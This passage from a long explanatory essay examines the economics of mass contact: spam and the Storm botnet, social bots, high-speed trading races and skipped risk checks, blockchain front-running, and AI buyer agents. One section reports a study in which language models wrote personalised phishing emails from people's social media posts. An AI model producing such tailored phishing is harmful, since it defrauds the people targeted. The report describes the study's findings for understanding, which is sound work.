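$$q\,m > c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{c}{m}$$

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) puts the cost of paper advertising at 25 cents or more per letter. The going rate for spam was a bit under $80 per million messages. If each sale brings $50 in profit, letters make money only when more than 1 recipient in 200 buys, while spam at that rate needs only 1 buyer in 625,000.

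If a fraction q of recipients buy, each sale brings in m, and each message costs c, the total profit from n messages is n(qm − c). This keeps growing with n as long as the response rate holds up, so a sender who profits from one message has no reason to stop at a thousand or a million. Suppose 1 recipient in 500,000 buys. A spammer who sends a million messages a day makes two sales on average, which bring in $100 and leave $20 after $80 in sending costs. At 10,000 messages a day, the same spammer would wait an average of 50 days for a sale.

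A careful seller, by contrast, spends a minute checking that each recipient might want the offer. If the seller's time is worth $15 an hour, each message costs 25 cents, and the seller can send 480 in an eight-hour day. If 1% of the recipients buy, the seller earns $240 a day and keeps $120 after costs, which is six times the spammer's profit. But the spammer sends more than 99.9% of the messages, so recipients would mostly meet the spammer.

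### Inside the Storm botnet

To find real values for q, Kanich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent spam. Storm's master servers gave out address lists and message templates. Some of the hijacked computers, called proxies, passed these on, and the rest sent the mail. In spring 2008 the researchers ran eight proxies of their own and changed the links in the templates passing through them, so that anyone who clicked landed on a harmless copy of the spammers' website. Nobody received extra spam because of the experiment.

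One copy imitated an online pharmacy. When a visitor clicked "Checkout", the site returned an error and the researchers counted a sale, though they could not tell whether the visitor would have paid.

| Pharmacy campaign, 26 days in 2008 | Number | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses that the botnet tried to reach | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
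| Visits to the website by people | 10,522 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 1 in 12.4 million |

The 28 purchases would have come to $2,731.88, or about $8 per million messages, and the pharmacy probably kept around half of that. A spammer who paid the going rate of nearly $80 per million would have lost heavily, because sending had to be about 20 times cheaper to break even. The campaign was therefore too expensive for anyone without a botnet. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's operators were probably running it themselves, on computers they had already hijacked.

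The researchers estimated that they had seen 1.5% of Storm, which would put the whole pharmacy campaign's revenue at about $7,000 a day, a figure based on 28 people. They warned strongly against applying their response rates to other campaigns.

Storm also sent a second kind of message, advertising a fake electronic postcard, that led to a program that made the recipient's computer part of the botnet. The researchers substituted a harmless program. Of 83.7 million messages, 316 led someone to run it, about one in 265,000. One selection example in the first section assumed that one contact in a hundred produces another copy. Storm's rate was more than 2,000 times lower, yet the researchers estimated that such campaigns could add 3,500 to 8,500 computers a day. A very high contact rate can therefore sustain growth even when almost everyone ignores the messages. But the people who ran the program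 had not chosen to join a botnet, so this is evidence about infection, not about whether people would adopt an AI agent because it wrote to them.

Even the pharmacy's visitors were a skewed sample. Automated crawlers, many of them presumably run by security researchers, made up 10% of the IP addresses that followed links from the spam but made 87% of the non-image requests.

Most of the cost of this business falls on people who never buy anything. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, or roughly $100 of cost for each dollar of revenue. Including costs outside America would make the ratio higher. In an earlier version, Reiley and Rao (2012) calculated that the ratio was three times that of car theft. A spammer can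 profit from a message that wastes a few seconds for each of a million people, because c does not include those seconds.

These figures all date from around 2010, but spam has remained common. The security company Kaspersky (2026) classified 44.99% of the world's email traffic in 2025 as spam, a category that includes scams, phishing and malware. The figure comes from the company's own monitoring, so other providers may see a different share.

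### Accounts that shared first

Social media allows a more direct test than email of who reaches people first, because each post carries a time. For *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (2017), Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues collected every public tweet that linked to articles from 120 websites that fact-checkers and news organisations had listed as unreliable. They found 13.6 million such tweets between May 2016 and March 2017, linking to 389,569 articles.

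Shao and colleagues used Botometer, a program from their own laboratory at Indiana University, to decide which accounts were bots. Botometer compares more than a thousand features of an account, such as its timing, its vocabulary and who retweets whom, with those of accounts that people have already labelled as human or bot. It gives each account a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted any account scoring above 0.5 as a bot.

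In a random sample of accounts that had shared at least one of the articles, 6% were bots by this measure, and they had produced 31% of the tweets. These figures are the population share and the share of contacts in the sampling formula, so the average bot posted about seven times as often as the average other account. Botometer labelled 33% of the most active spreaders as bots.

Shao and colleagues measured who came first only for the 1,000 articles that spread most widely. They sampled 60,000 of the accounts that spread them and looked at the first hour after each article appeared on Twitter. Accounts with high bot scores were common in the first few seconds. Some bots also targeted users with many followers, whose retweets would carry a link much further. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets that all linked to the same false claim about illegal voting.

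Shao and colleagues conjecture that early sharing by bots helps an article go viral. Their timing data can't test this, because all 1,000 articles had already gone viral. If bots share every article from these websites within seconds, unnoticed articles would show the same pattern. The early bots might also include the websites' own accounts, posting each new article automatically. Automated accounts would still have come first, but that would be little evidence of a coordinated effort to manipulate readers.

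### Were they bots?

All of this depends on Botometer, and Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) argue in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* that most of the accounts it labels as bots belong to people. When they ran it on members of the US Congress in April 2018, it labelled 47% of them as bots. A year later it labelled 0.4%, perhaps because somebody had added the members to the training data as examples of humans. It still mislabelled many accounts in other groups, from 10.5% of NASA-related accounts to 35.9% of the staff at a German news agency.

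Gallwitz and Kreil also repeated a study of the Twitter followers of German political parties. The original study had found that 9.9% were bots during the 2017 election campaign. With the same threshold in 2019, Gallwitz and Kreil got 51.8%, and with the usual, lower threshold they got 67%. They then read the tweets of every 2,500th account on their list of supposed bots. In this and other checks, they inspected hundreds of accounts and found no social bots, by which they meant automated accounts that pose as people to manipulate opinion.

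Botometer did better in other tests. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) cites an independent evaluation by Echeverria and colleagues (2018), in which the program detected over 90% of the bots in most datasets, though the rate varied widely between types of bot. The two results are compatible, because a detector can catch most bots and still flag more people than bots. If 20 of 1,000 accounts are bots, a detector that catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 10% of people will flag 18 bots and 98 people, so 84% of the accounts it flags will be human.

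Gallwitz and Kreil did not recheck the accounts in Shao and colleagues' sample. But only 6% of that sample was classified as bots, so mislabeling about 6% of humans could account for all of them. Shao and colleagues report that their conclusions hold at other thresholds and that Botometer doesn't simply give higher scores to busier accounts. Those checks answer some objections, but neither confirms that a particular account was automated.

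The dispute weakens some of their findings more than others. They found that people retweeted bots as often as they retweeted other people, and inferred that people can't tell the difference. But if many of the "bots" were people, we would expect equal treatment. The dispute matters much less for the concentration of tweets, because 6% of the accounts produced 31% of the tweets and readers met those accounts disproportionately often, whether software or people ran them. The timing result is somewhere in between. Few people could find an article, read it and share it within seconds of its first appearance, so automation is plausible there even if Botometer is unreliable elsewhere.

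Newer data has not settled the matter. *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?* (2024) counts 65,749 bots in a large misinformation dataset, 16% of the accounts, and finds that they mainly repost what others have written. Such a count depends on accurate labels, and *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (2023) describes problems with many of the labelled datasets that researchers use to train and test bot detectors.

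### What AI changes in the rule

AI can make it cheaper for spammers to write messages worth reading, though it can't lower their delivery costs by much because delivery was already nearly free. In the earlier example, the careful seller paid 25 cents per message for a minute of attention to each recipient. If a language model can do similar research for a tenth of a cent, senders can afford to tailor messages in bulk and no longer have to choose between a high response rate and a high contact rate.

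*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested the writing part in a laboratory. Its system gave five language models a person's public social media posts and had them use the details to write phishing emails (messages that trick the reader into giving something away). The models had instructions to write nothing when the posts offered too little to work with, so the number of emails varied by model. On average, two emails to the same person had only 20 to 23% of their combined distinct words in common. Storm's operators had to vary their messages with templates and word lists. Varied wording makes it harder for a filter to link emails from the same campaign, but it doesn't show how many recipients would fall for them.

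The cost of phone calls has further to fall, since a call traditionally needs a person. Suppose a caller earns $15 an hour and makes ten calls an hour, so each call costs $1.50, and a successful scam brings in $150. The scam breaks even if one call in 100 succeeds. If an AI voice can make the same call for 5 cents, it breaks even at one in 3,000. Many more people would then be worth calling, even if the AI were much less persuasive than the person it replaced.

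Estimates of how much spam AI has written have the same problem as Botometer. They depend on a classifier, and when AI-written messages are rare, its false positives can outnumber the messages it correctly flags. Even an accurate share would show only how spammers write, since it could rise to 100% without people receiving more spam or responding to it more often.

Attacks on computer systems show the same gap between volume and success. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used automated hacking tools, built for testing an organisation's own defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. But the NCSC said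 that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no new capabilities. In its annual review, the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals much (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

In the sampling formula, the contact rate has risen, but the acceptance rate may not have changed. The number of break-ins is the product of the two, so if attackers make ten times as many attempts and each is half as likely to succeed, there are still five times as many victims. The NCSC's announcement gives neither number, so we don't know how much successful attacks have increased. Three weeks earlier, officials were describing a surge in software flaws that companies were finding and fixing, but said that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented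 rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Defenders can use cheap automation too, and an organisation that installs the patches lowers the acceptance rate for every attacker.

### Why most people see so little spam

Most people don't encounter spam constantly, even if it makes up nearly half of all email, because mail providers check each message in several ways before anyone sees it.

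Sender authentication comes first. A domain owner can use the SPF standard to list the servers allowed to send the domain's mail, and DKIM to add a cryptographic signature to each message. A third standard, DMARC, lets the owner ask other providers to reject or set aside messages that fail these checks. Newer schemes apply a similar idea to web agents that sign their requests. Authentication shows which domain is responsible for a message, but not whether the domain's owner is honest, since a spammer can buy a domain and sign every message.

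Reputation systems track senders by that identity or by IP address. They lower a sender's score when recipients complain or when the sender writes to spam traps, addresses that no real person uses. At the time of the Storm experiment, one widely used blacklist contained 4 to 6 million IP addresses that had written to such traps. Kanich and colleagues compared delivery before and after Storm's computers appeared on the list, and found that most domains accepted less of their mail afterwards. They could not rule out that the domains had instead begun to recognise the messages. Either way, contacting everybody had become a disadvantage, because a sender who writes to millions of addresses will hit many traps, while one who writes to 480 chosen customers will probably hit none.

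Content filters then examine the message itself. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) explains that developers train these filters on wanted and unwanted mail, using features such as how often certain words occur. The filter scores each new message and treats it as spam if the score exceeds a threshold.

Together these checks can be very effective. Kanich and colleagues had Storm also send its pharmacy spam to test accounts. About 1 message in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, 1 in 58,000 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A filtering appliance in the researchers' own department, with slightly permissive settings, let through 1 in 760. They caution against ranking the services on the basis of one short campaign. If every provider had filtered as well as Gmail, about 24,000 pharmacy messages would have reached an inbox, and 44% of those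 would have had to lead to a visit to account for the 10,522 visits that occurred. This suggests that most of the visitors had weaker filters or checked their spam folders.

*An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* cites a more recent detection rate of 99.9% for Google. At that rate, and with Kaspersky's spam share of 45%, 100,000 incoming emails would include about 45,000 spam messages, of which 45 would reach the inbox alongside 55,000 wanted emails. Spam would then make up less than 0.1% of what the recipient sees. This estimate combines one company's traffic with another's detection rate, and no filter can count the spam it misses, but the true share would have to be many times higher for spam to dominate a typical inbox.

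Filters also affect the sender's rule. Write a for the acceptance rate and s for the chance that a recipient who sees the message buys, so that q = as. A filter that cuts a to a tenth cuts the income from each message to a tenth. A spammer whose income per message no longer covers c will quit. One whose income still exceeds c has to send ten times as many messages to bring in the same total. Kanich and colleagues describe how spammers responded to blacklists by sending through hijacked computers with clean records, and to content filters by varying their messages and sending even more. A better filter can therefore increase the total amount of spam sent while reducing the amount that reaches inboxes.

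### What the filters cost

Filters also discard some wanted mail. If the filter in the example wrongly discarded 1 in 1,000 wanted messages, the recipient would lose 55 of them, more than the 45 spam messages that got through. These losses are harder to notice, because the recipient can see a spam message in the inbox and delete it in a second but may never learn that a job offer went to the spam folder. New senders have a particular problem because they have no reputation yet. A filter may have trouble telling a small firm that has never sent spam from a spammer who bought a domain yesterday.

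Blocking spam also costs money. Anti-spam technology was already a multi-billion-dollar industry in 2008, and Rao and Reiley note that their $20 billion estimate would have been much higher without this private investment.

Large email providers also have an advantage in filtering spam. A provider with hundreds of millions of mailboxes can see one campaign arrive in thousands of them within minutes, while a small company receives only two odd messages. Reiley and Rao argue that these economies of scale helped concentrate email in a few large providers. Their users get good protection, but a change in one provider's rules can cut off an honest sender from a large part of the public, and the sender has little choice but to comply.

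Outside the large providers, Kanich and colleagues found many small domains that seemed to have no effective defence against spam. Each received only a little of Storm's mail, but together they had a significant number of users. In 2008, spam made up roughly the same share of the mail these users saw as it did of all email traffic, while Gmail users saw hardly any, although Storm was sending spam to both groups.

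## Electronic trading: when the first message wins

Unlike spammers, who reach more people by sending more messages, traders on a stock exchange need only one message if it arrives before everyone else's, so their response time can matter more than their contact rate. Checking an order before sending it takes time, and for some years American brokers let certain customers skip the checks. This is one of the clearest cases of competition for speed working against a safety measure.

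### How one message takes the whole prize

Most exchanges run an order book, a list of offers to buy or sell at stated prices. If nobody is willing to trade at a new order's price, the order waits in the book, and its owner can cancel it at any time. When a matching order arrives, the trade happens at the waiting order's price. If several waiting orders match, the one with the best price trades first, and if prices are equal, the oldest order does.

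Many of the waiting orders come from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell the same share and earn the difference between the two prices (the spread). Suppose a market maker offers to buy a share at £9.99 and to sell 1,000 of them at £10.00. Then a futures contract on the stock index jumps, and everyone watching can work out that the share is now worth £10.02. The £10.00 offer is now a stale quote. Anyone who buys the 1,000 shares at that price can sell them moments later for a profit of £20, so other traders rush to buy while the market maker rushes to cancel. Traders call buying at the stale price latency arbitrage, or sniping.

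The exchange's computer processes messages about a given share one at a time, even if many arrive at the same instant. If a request to buy all 1,000 shares is processed first, its sender makes the whole £20 and every other buyer gets nothing, but if the cancellation is processed first, nobody makes anything.

Suppose two trading firms have identical equipment and each needs 20 microseconds (millionths of a second) to react. One adds a risk check that takes 5 microseconds, perhaps to confirm that the order isn't absurdly large. Its orders now arrive after 25 microseconds, so it loses every race against the other firm.

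In electronic trading, a single event starts every firm at once, and computers' response times vary little, so a small fixed delay can decide nearly every race. The first-contact formula instead assumes that contacts come at random moments. If the firms' response times varied in that way around averages of 20 and 25 microseconds, the slower firm would still be first 44% of the time. An AI buyer that takes the first offer could start a similar race among sellers.

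### What the losers' messages revealed

Sniping was long difficult to measure because ordinary market data records only the messages that change the order book, so a trader who arrives too late leaves no trace. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used data that the UK's financial regulator had demanded from the London Stock Exchange. The data contained 2.2 billion messages about the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015, including the exchange's replies to failed requests.

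The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market, at almost the same time. At least one had to succeed and at least one had to fail. The participants could all be trying to trade, or some could be trying to cancel orders.

| London Stock Exchange, autumn 2015 | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in each FTSE 100 share | 537, about one a minute |
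| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 microseconds |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume that took place in races | 22% |
| Average prize | About £2 |
| Races won by the top six firms | 82% |
| Losses in races that fell to the top six firms | 87% |

The same six firms could account for most of the wins and most of the losses because they entered so many races. They did about 80% of the sniping by volume but supplied only 42% of the offers that were sniped. A slower market maker with a stale quote would therefore usually meet one of these six firms, however many other traders were active on the exchange.

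Each race was worth little, but together the races were worth about half a basis point (0.005%) of trading volume, or about £5 on a £100,000 trade. Market makers have to recover this money from other customers by setting wider spreads. Aquilina and colleagues divided the cost of races, 0.53 basis points of the trading outside them, by the average spread that traders paid, just over 3 basis points. They concluded that eliminating the races would lower the market's cost of liquidity, roughly the price of trading immediately, by 17%. They also estimated that such races are worth about $5 billion a year worldwide in shares alone.

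That total could be anywhere from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together two messages must arrive to count as a race. With the longest window the researchers tried, 3 milliseconds, races made up 44% of FTSE 100 volume rather than 22%. The 17% figure is calculated for a hypothetical market without races, and it assumes that market makers would pass on their savings.

Aquilina and colleagues measured how fast firms were but not which checks they ran, so a winner could have been a careful firm with a better cable. A firm that spent 5 microseconds on a check would also lose almost every race, but not all of them. In about 4% of the races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after a loser's, but the exchange's systems passed it along faster.

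Fast traders can reasonably argue that a market maker who can cancel a stale quote quickly runs less risk and can offer everyone better prices. *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago (2010), cites evidence that automated trading narrowed spreads. Aquilina and colleagues agree that the move from trading floors to computers made trading cheaper on the whole, but note that most of the fall in costs seems to have come by the mid-2000s, when firms still measured their races in milliseconds. In the London data, even market makers among the fastest firms lost money on the quotes that others took in races. The savings from automation are therefore much better established than any benefit from the last few microseconds of speed.

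### When brokers let customers skip the checks

A stock exchange is a gated environment, because only registered brokers can be members and send it orders. But brokers lend their identification codes to customers such as hedge funds, and remain legally responsible for what the customers do with them. The customers' orders normally pass through the broker's computers, which can reject an order that exceeds the customer's credit, has an implausible price or seems to duplicate an earlier one.

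With "naked" access, some customers sent their orders straight to the exchange without any of these checks. The exchange could see which broker's code an order carried, but the broker might not learn about the order until after it had traded. The Chicago Fed explained in 2010 that customers wanted naked access because the checks slowed them down. One research firm estimated that naked access accounted for 38% of US share trading, while a broker writing to the regulator gave a range of 10 to 38%.

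The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the danger in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). A trading program could send more than 1,000 orders a second. If one malfunctioned and kept ordering 300 shares at $20 each, and nobody noticed for two minutes, it would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million. In 2008, the futures broker MF Global lost $141.5 million when a rogue trader made trades that its systems should have stopped, but somebody had removed the trading limits to make the system faster.

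Some brokers refused to offer naked access because they thought it too risky. The SEC warned that without a rule, these brokers "could be compelled by competitive and economic pressures" to offer it anyway. This is almost exactly the selection argument, applied to a real market. But the SEC was making a prediction, and it didn't name any broker that had given in.

At least one large broker did not let customers bypass its checks. In *"Naked" Sponsored Access*, Goldman Sachs said that it checked all customer orders before they reached an exchange, and that it supported making such checks mandatory. A firm of that size could perhaps withstand losing customers who cared about microseconds. It also stood to gain from a rule that took away its competitors' speed advantage.

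In the London figures, each of 100 shares has 537 races a day, and the average prize per race is £2, so about £107,000 is at stake every day. Suppose two equally fast firms compete for this money. If both check their orders, each wins half, or about £54,000. If one drops its check, it takes the whole £107,000, and the other has to drop its own check to get its half back. Both firms then win £54,000 again, but neither has any protection against its own mistakes.

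### What the rule changed

Requiring every firm to run the checks breaks this cycle, because a careful firm no longer loses races to rivals that skip them. The SEC did so in November 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. Brokers must automatically screen every order before it reaches an exchange, using controls they operate themselves, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. The broker Wedbush Securities told the SEC that filtering all orders would help by "eliminating the performance or speed differential".

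Smaller trading firms objected to the rule. One commenter told the SEC that the added delay would make some of their trading programs unworkable. The SEC expected brokers to spend an average of about $51,000 each on initial technology, while several firms predicted costs from $500,000 to more than $2 million a year. The SEC conceded that the rule could push some small firms out of the market but judged that the added safety justified it. The rule therefore favoured caution, but probably also large firms, which can spread the cost of a control system over more trades.

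On the day the SEC adopted the rule, Lime Brokerage (2010), which was advertising its own product, claimed that its full set of checks added less than 10 microseconds. *Aite: Naked Access Ready for Reform*, published by WatersTechnology, reports an estimate that a typical connection through a broker took 4 to 8 milliseconds, at least 400 times as long. If both numbers are roughly right, most of the delay came from things like distance and slow general-purpose systems, and a broker could remove most of it without removing any checks.

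A delay of ten microseconds could still lose a race, since the most common winning margin in London five years later was 5 to 10 microseconds. So once the checks were compulsory, brokers kept competing on speed by making the checks faster. The trade publication Advanced Trading described an "arms race" among brokers that served the fastest clients. Another, Markets Media, reported that firms were building the checks into specialised chips that could complete them in nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

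*How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (Chicago Fed, 2012) draws on interviews with more than 30 technology vendors, brokers, trading firms and exchange professionals. Most of the trading firms that built their own systems ran fewer checks on some strategies than on others, and said they did this to save time. They cut back on checks where they thought speed was most profitable.

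A few firms said they could alter old code and start using it within minutes. Two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms (those that trade with their own money) and every exchange had experienced at least one out-of-control program. One trading firm had two such incidents, the second caused by a mistake in fixing the first. These numbers come from a small group of firms that agreed to talk, so they can't establish how often such failures happened across the industry.

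The Chicago Fed also noted that a check run by the exchange itself slows all its users equally. Accepting the check therefore can't make a careful firm lose a race to a careless one on that exchange. But some brokers had come to rely entirely on the exchanges' checks, which didn't catch everything. One exchange said it could spot a runaway program that moved prices sharply but not one that slowly built up a large position.

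### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A software error nearly bankrupted Knight Capital, which handled around 10% of trading in US-listed shares, about a year after the Market Access Rule took effect. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) is the SEC's account of what happened.

To prepare for a new New York Stock Exchange program starting on August 1, 2012, Knight wrote new code for the system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician copying the code missed one of the system's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched this function on.

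The old function had counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the system without testing whether the function still worked. So when customers' orders reached the eighth server on August 1, the function kept sending out smaller orders even after the customers' orders had been filled. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It bought about $3.5 billion of shares that it didn't want and sold another $3.15 billion that it didn't own. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

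Several simple precautions could have prevented or limited this. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but nobody acted on them. No program compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it didn't stop any trading. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

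Knight's case is strong evidence of what missing checks can cost, but weaker evidence that competition for speed removes them. The SEC did not find that Knight had left out the checks to save microseconds, and the faulty system was handling small orders from ordinary investors. Knight may have hurried because the SEC had approved the exchange's program less than a month before it began, but the SEC did not blame the deadline.

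Knight lost much more in the market than through the regulator's penalty. The SEC (2013) settled for $12 million, less than 3% of Knight's trading loss, in its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. Three large online brokers stopped sending Knight orders for a time. In July 2013, Knight's parent company combined with GETCO, a high-speed trading firm. GETCO had supported applying the rule to firms that trade with their own money, and had told the SEC that this would create common expectations for firms to police themselves. In this case the careless firm lost its independence, and the firm it combined with was both fast and in favour of compulsory checks.

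Spammers seldom face anything like this, because spam mostly harms the people who receive it. A trading firm risks its own money on every order. Knight itself bore most of the damage, but other investors were affected too. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half the trading, so some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones.

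Even so, losses like Knight's may be too rare to change how other firms behave. Suppose that skipping a check earns a firm the extra £54,000 a day from the earlier example, but carries a 1 in 5,000 chance each day of losing £400 million. The average loss is £80,000 a day, so skipping the check loses money on average. Yet 78% of the firms that skipped it would get through five years without a disaster, and each would have earned about £67 million more than a careful competitor. Anyone who copied the most profitable firms during those years would therefore skip the check too.

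### When everyone can see the next order

The signal in the London races was public news about prices, but on a public blockchain it can be another person's order. A blockchain such as Ethereum is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together. A transaction usually waits in a public queue before it enters the record, so bots can read it and act before it completes.

*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian and colleagues, 2019) examined such bots on decentralised exchanges, where software holds the assets and sets the prices. Whoever assembles the next batch of transactions chooses their order and has a reason to favour those that pay higher fees, so a bot that arrives a few microseconds earlier isn't guaranteed an earlier place. The paper modelled the resulting bidding contests, which it called priority gas auctions ("gas" is Ethereum's unit for fees).

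A simple example shows how ordinary users can lose. Many decentralised exchanges keep a pool of two assets and set the price so that the two quantities, multiplied together, stay constant. Take a pool with 100 coins and $100,000. A user sends an order to spend $10,000 on coins, which would buy 9.09 of them if nobody interfered. A bot sees the waiting order and pays a higher fee to go first:

1. The bot spends $5,000 and receives 4.76 coins, which pushes up the price.
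2. The user's $10,000 goes through at the higher price and buys only 8.28 coins, 9% fewer than expected. This pushes the price up further.
3. The bot sells its 4.76 coins back to the pool for about $5,970.

The bot has made about $970 before fees without estimating what the coin is worth. If several bots notice the same order, they bid against each other for first place. Most of the $970 can then go in fees to whoever sequences the transactions, but the user loses just as much as with one bot.

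Traditional markets have rules against exploiting customers' orders like this. In 2009 the SEC found that Merrill Lynch had failed to protect confidential order information, which had allowed day traders to trade ahead of one of its large customers. On a blockchain the waiting orders are public, so users have to protect themselves. They can limit the price they will accept. If the user in the example had refused to accept fewer than 9 coins, step 2 would have failed, and the bot would have paid a fee and been left holding the coins it had bought. Users can also send the order privately to someone who assembles transactions, which hides it from the bots but requires trusting that person.

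### Taking away the prize for being first

The Market Access Rule made all brokers run checks while leaving the race in place. Exchanges could also change how they process orders, so that being a few microseconds faster is worth almost nothing. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed one way to do this in 2015, called frequent batch auctions:

1. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, say a tenth of a second, without processing any of them.
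2. When the interval ends, it treats all the orders as if they had arrived together and finds the single price at which the most shares can change hands.
3. Everyone who trades does so at that price. Orders that didn't trade can wait for the next auction.

The market maker whose £10.00 offer has gone stale now has an average of a twentieth of a second to cancel it, thousands of times as long as the typical winning margin in London. If it still fails to cancel, the firms that want its shares have to outbid each other. Each knows that a share is worth £10.02, so they bid the auction price up to nearly that much, and most of the £20 goes back to the market maker.

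The firm with the 5-microsecond check can now compete on equal terms. The check matters only if the news breaks so late in the interval that the firm's order misses the deadline and its rival's doesn't. With an interval of 100,000 microseconds, that happens about one time in 20,000.

Stock exchanges have long used single auctions to open the trading day, but running one many times a second, all day long, is a much bigger change. Taiwan's stock exchange held auctions every few seconds for years, then switched to continuous trading in March 2020. That switch doesn't settle whether batching at much shorter intervals would work.

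A smaller change is a speed bump, which holds incoming orders for a short, fixed time before the exchange processes them. Delaying every message equally would not change which arrives first, so a speed bump protects market makers only if some price updates are exempt from the delay. At the US exchange IEX, incoming orders wait 350 microseconds, but the exchange can meanwhile update certain orders already on its book whose prices follow the wider market. By the time a sniper's order arrives, these prices are no longer stale.

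Other designs delay orders that would trade immediately but let cancellations through at once. If the delay were 3 milliseconds, the market maker in the example could almost always cancel before the snipers' orders took effect. It could also cancel when it noticed an honest investor buying the same share elsewhere, which would make its displayed prices less dependable. Several exchanges in the US and Britain proposed speed bumps between 2015 and 2019. When Aquilina and colleagues wrote, regulators worldwide had reached no broad agreement on how to respond to high-speed trading.

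The main objection to batching is that it delays price discovery, the process by which new information enters prices. A sniper who buys at £10.00 helps move the price towards £10.02. With auctions every tenth of a second, the official price would lag behind the news by up to that long. Somebody buying for a pension would hardly notice the delay, but it could be a problem for a trader who buys a share on one market and needs to sell a related contract on another immediately, because the second price might move during the wait.

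The objection is weaker for the kind of information that starts these races. By definition, many traders see it at almost the same moment, so the price would change at the next auction whether or not anyone had paid for a faster connection. The objection is stronger if only one exchange adopts batching. American shares trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, so traders who want to trade immediately could go elsewhere. The firms that profit most from races also have a strong reason to oppose a change. An exchange that acted alone would therefore risk losing business, much like a broker that refused to offer naked access before the SEC banned it.

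## AI buyers that take the first offer

A stock exchange has fixed rules for which order trades first, but an AI agent buying from other agents chooses which seller to trade with. It can make sellers compete on speed just by paying whoever answers first.

In such a market, the buyer's agent searches a directory and messages some of the sellers it finds. The sellers' agents answer its questions and send proposals, each listing items and a price, and the buyer pays for one. The proposals arrive one at a time, so the buyer must either pay for an acceptable one or wait for the next. Suppose one restaurant offers a meal for $11 after two seconds and another offers the same meal for $9 after five. A buyer that pays at once spends $11 and never sees the cheaper offer. The slower restaurant would lose the sale even at $5, but it would win if it replied four seconds sooner.

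### When stopping early makes sense

Taking the first offer isn't always a mistake, because waiting has a cost too. Suppose prices are spread evenly between $8 and $12, and the buyer has an offer at price p. The next offer is cheaper with probability (p − 8)/4, and if it is, it saves (p − 8)/2 on average. The expected saving from one more offer is therefore

$$\frac{p-8}{4}\cdot\frac{p-8}{2} = \frac{(p-8)^2}{8}$$

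The buyer should stop once the expected saving from another offer is less than the cost of getting it. A person who values the time each offer takes at 50 cents should accept anything below $10, which takes two offers on average. An agent that can get another offer for 2 cents should hold out for $8.40 or less, which takes about ten.

In the best-known experiment so far, AI buyers hardly compared offers at all, though AI agents should be much pickier than people. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect them to request and compare many quotes in parallel, at far lower cost than a human agent could.

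### Microsoft's simulated market

For that experiment, in *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a market in which AI models acted for both customers and businesses. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft. They invented all the customers and businesses, with one set of markets for Mexican restaurants and another for contractors. The smaller markets had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger ones had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

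Each customer wanted one to three items, such as a plate of flautas, and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. Search results gave only names and descriptions, so the buyer's agent had to ask sellers about the rest. Sellers could reply but could not start a conversation, so they could not contact huge numbers of strangers as spammers do.

The researchers scored purchase j by customer i with the formula

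$$U_{ij} = V_i F_{ij} - P_j$$

Here P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. V is how much the customer values the request, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. If the items cost $11 on average, V is $22. A suitable restaurant that charges $9 gives the customer a utility of $13, and one that charges $11 gives $11. A $9 restaurant without the outdoor seating gives −$9, so buying the wrong thing lowers the customer's utility much more than overpaying by $2.

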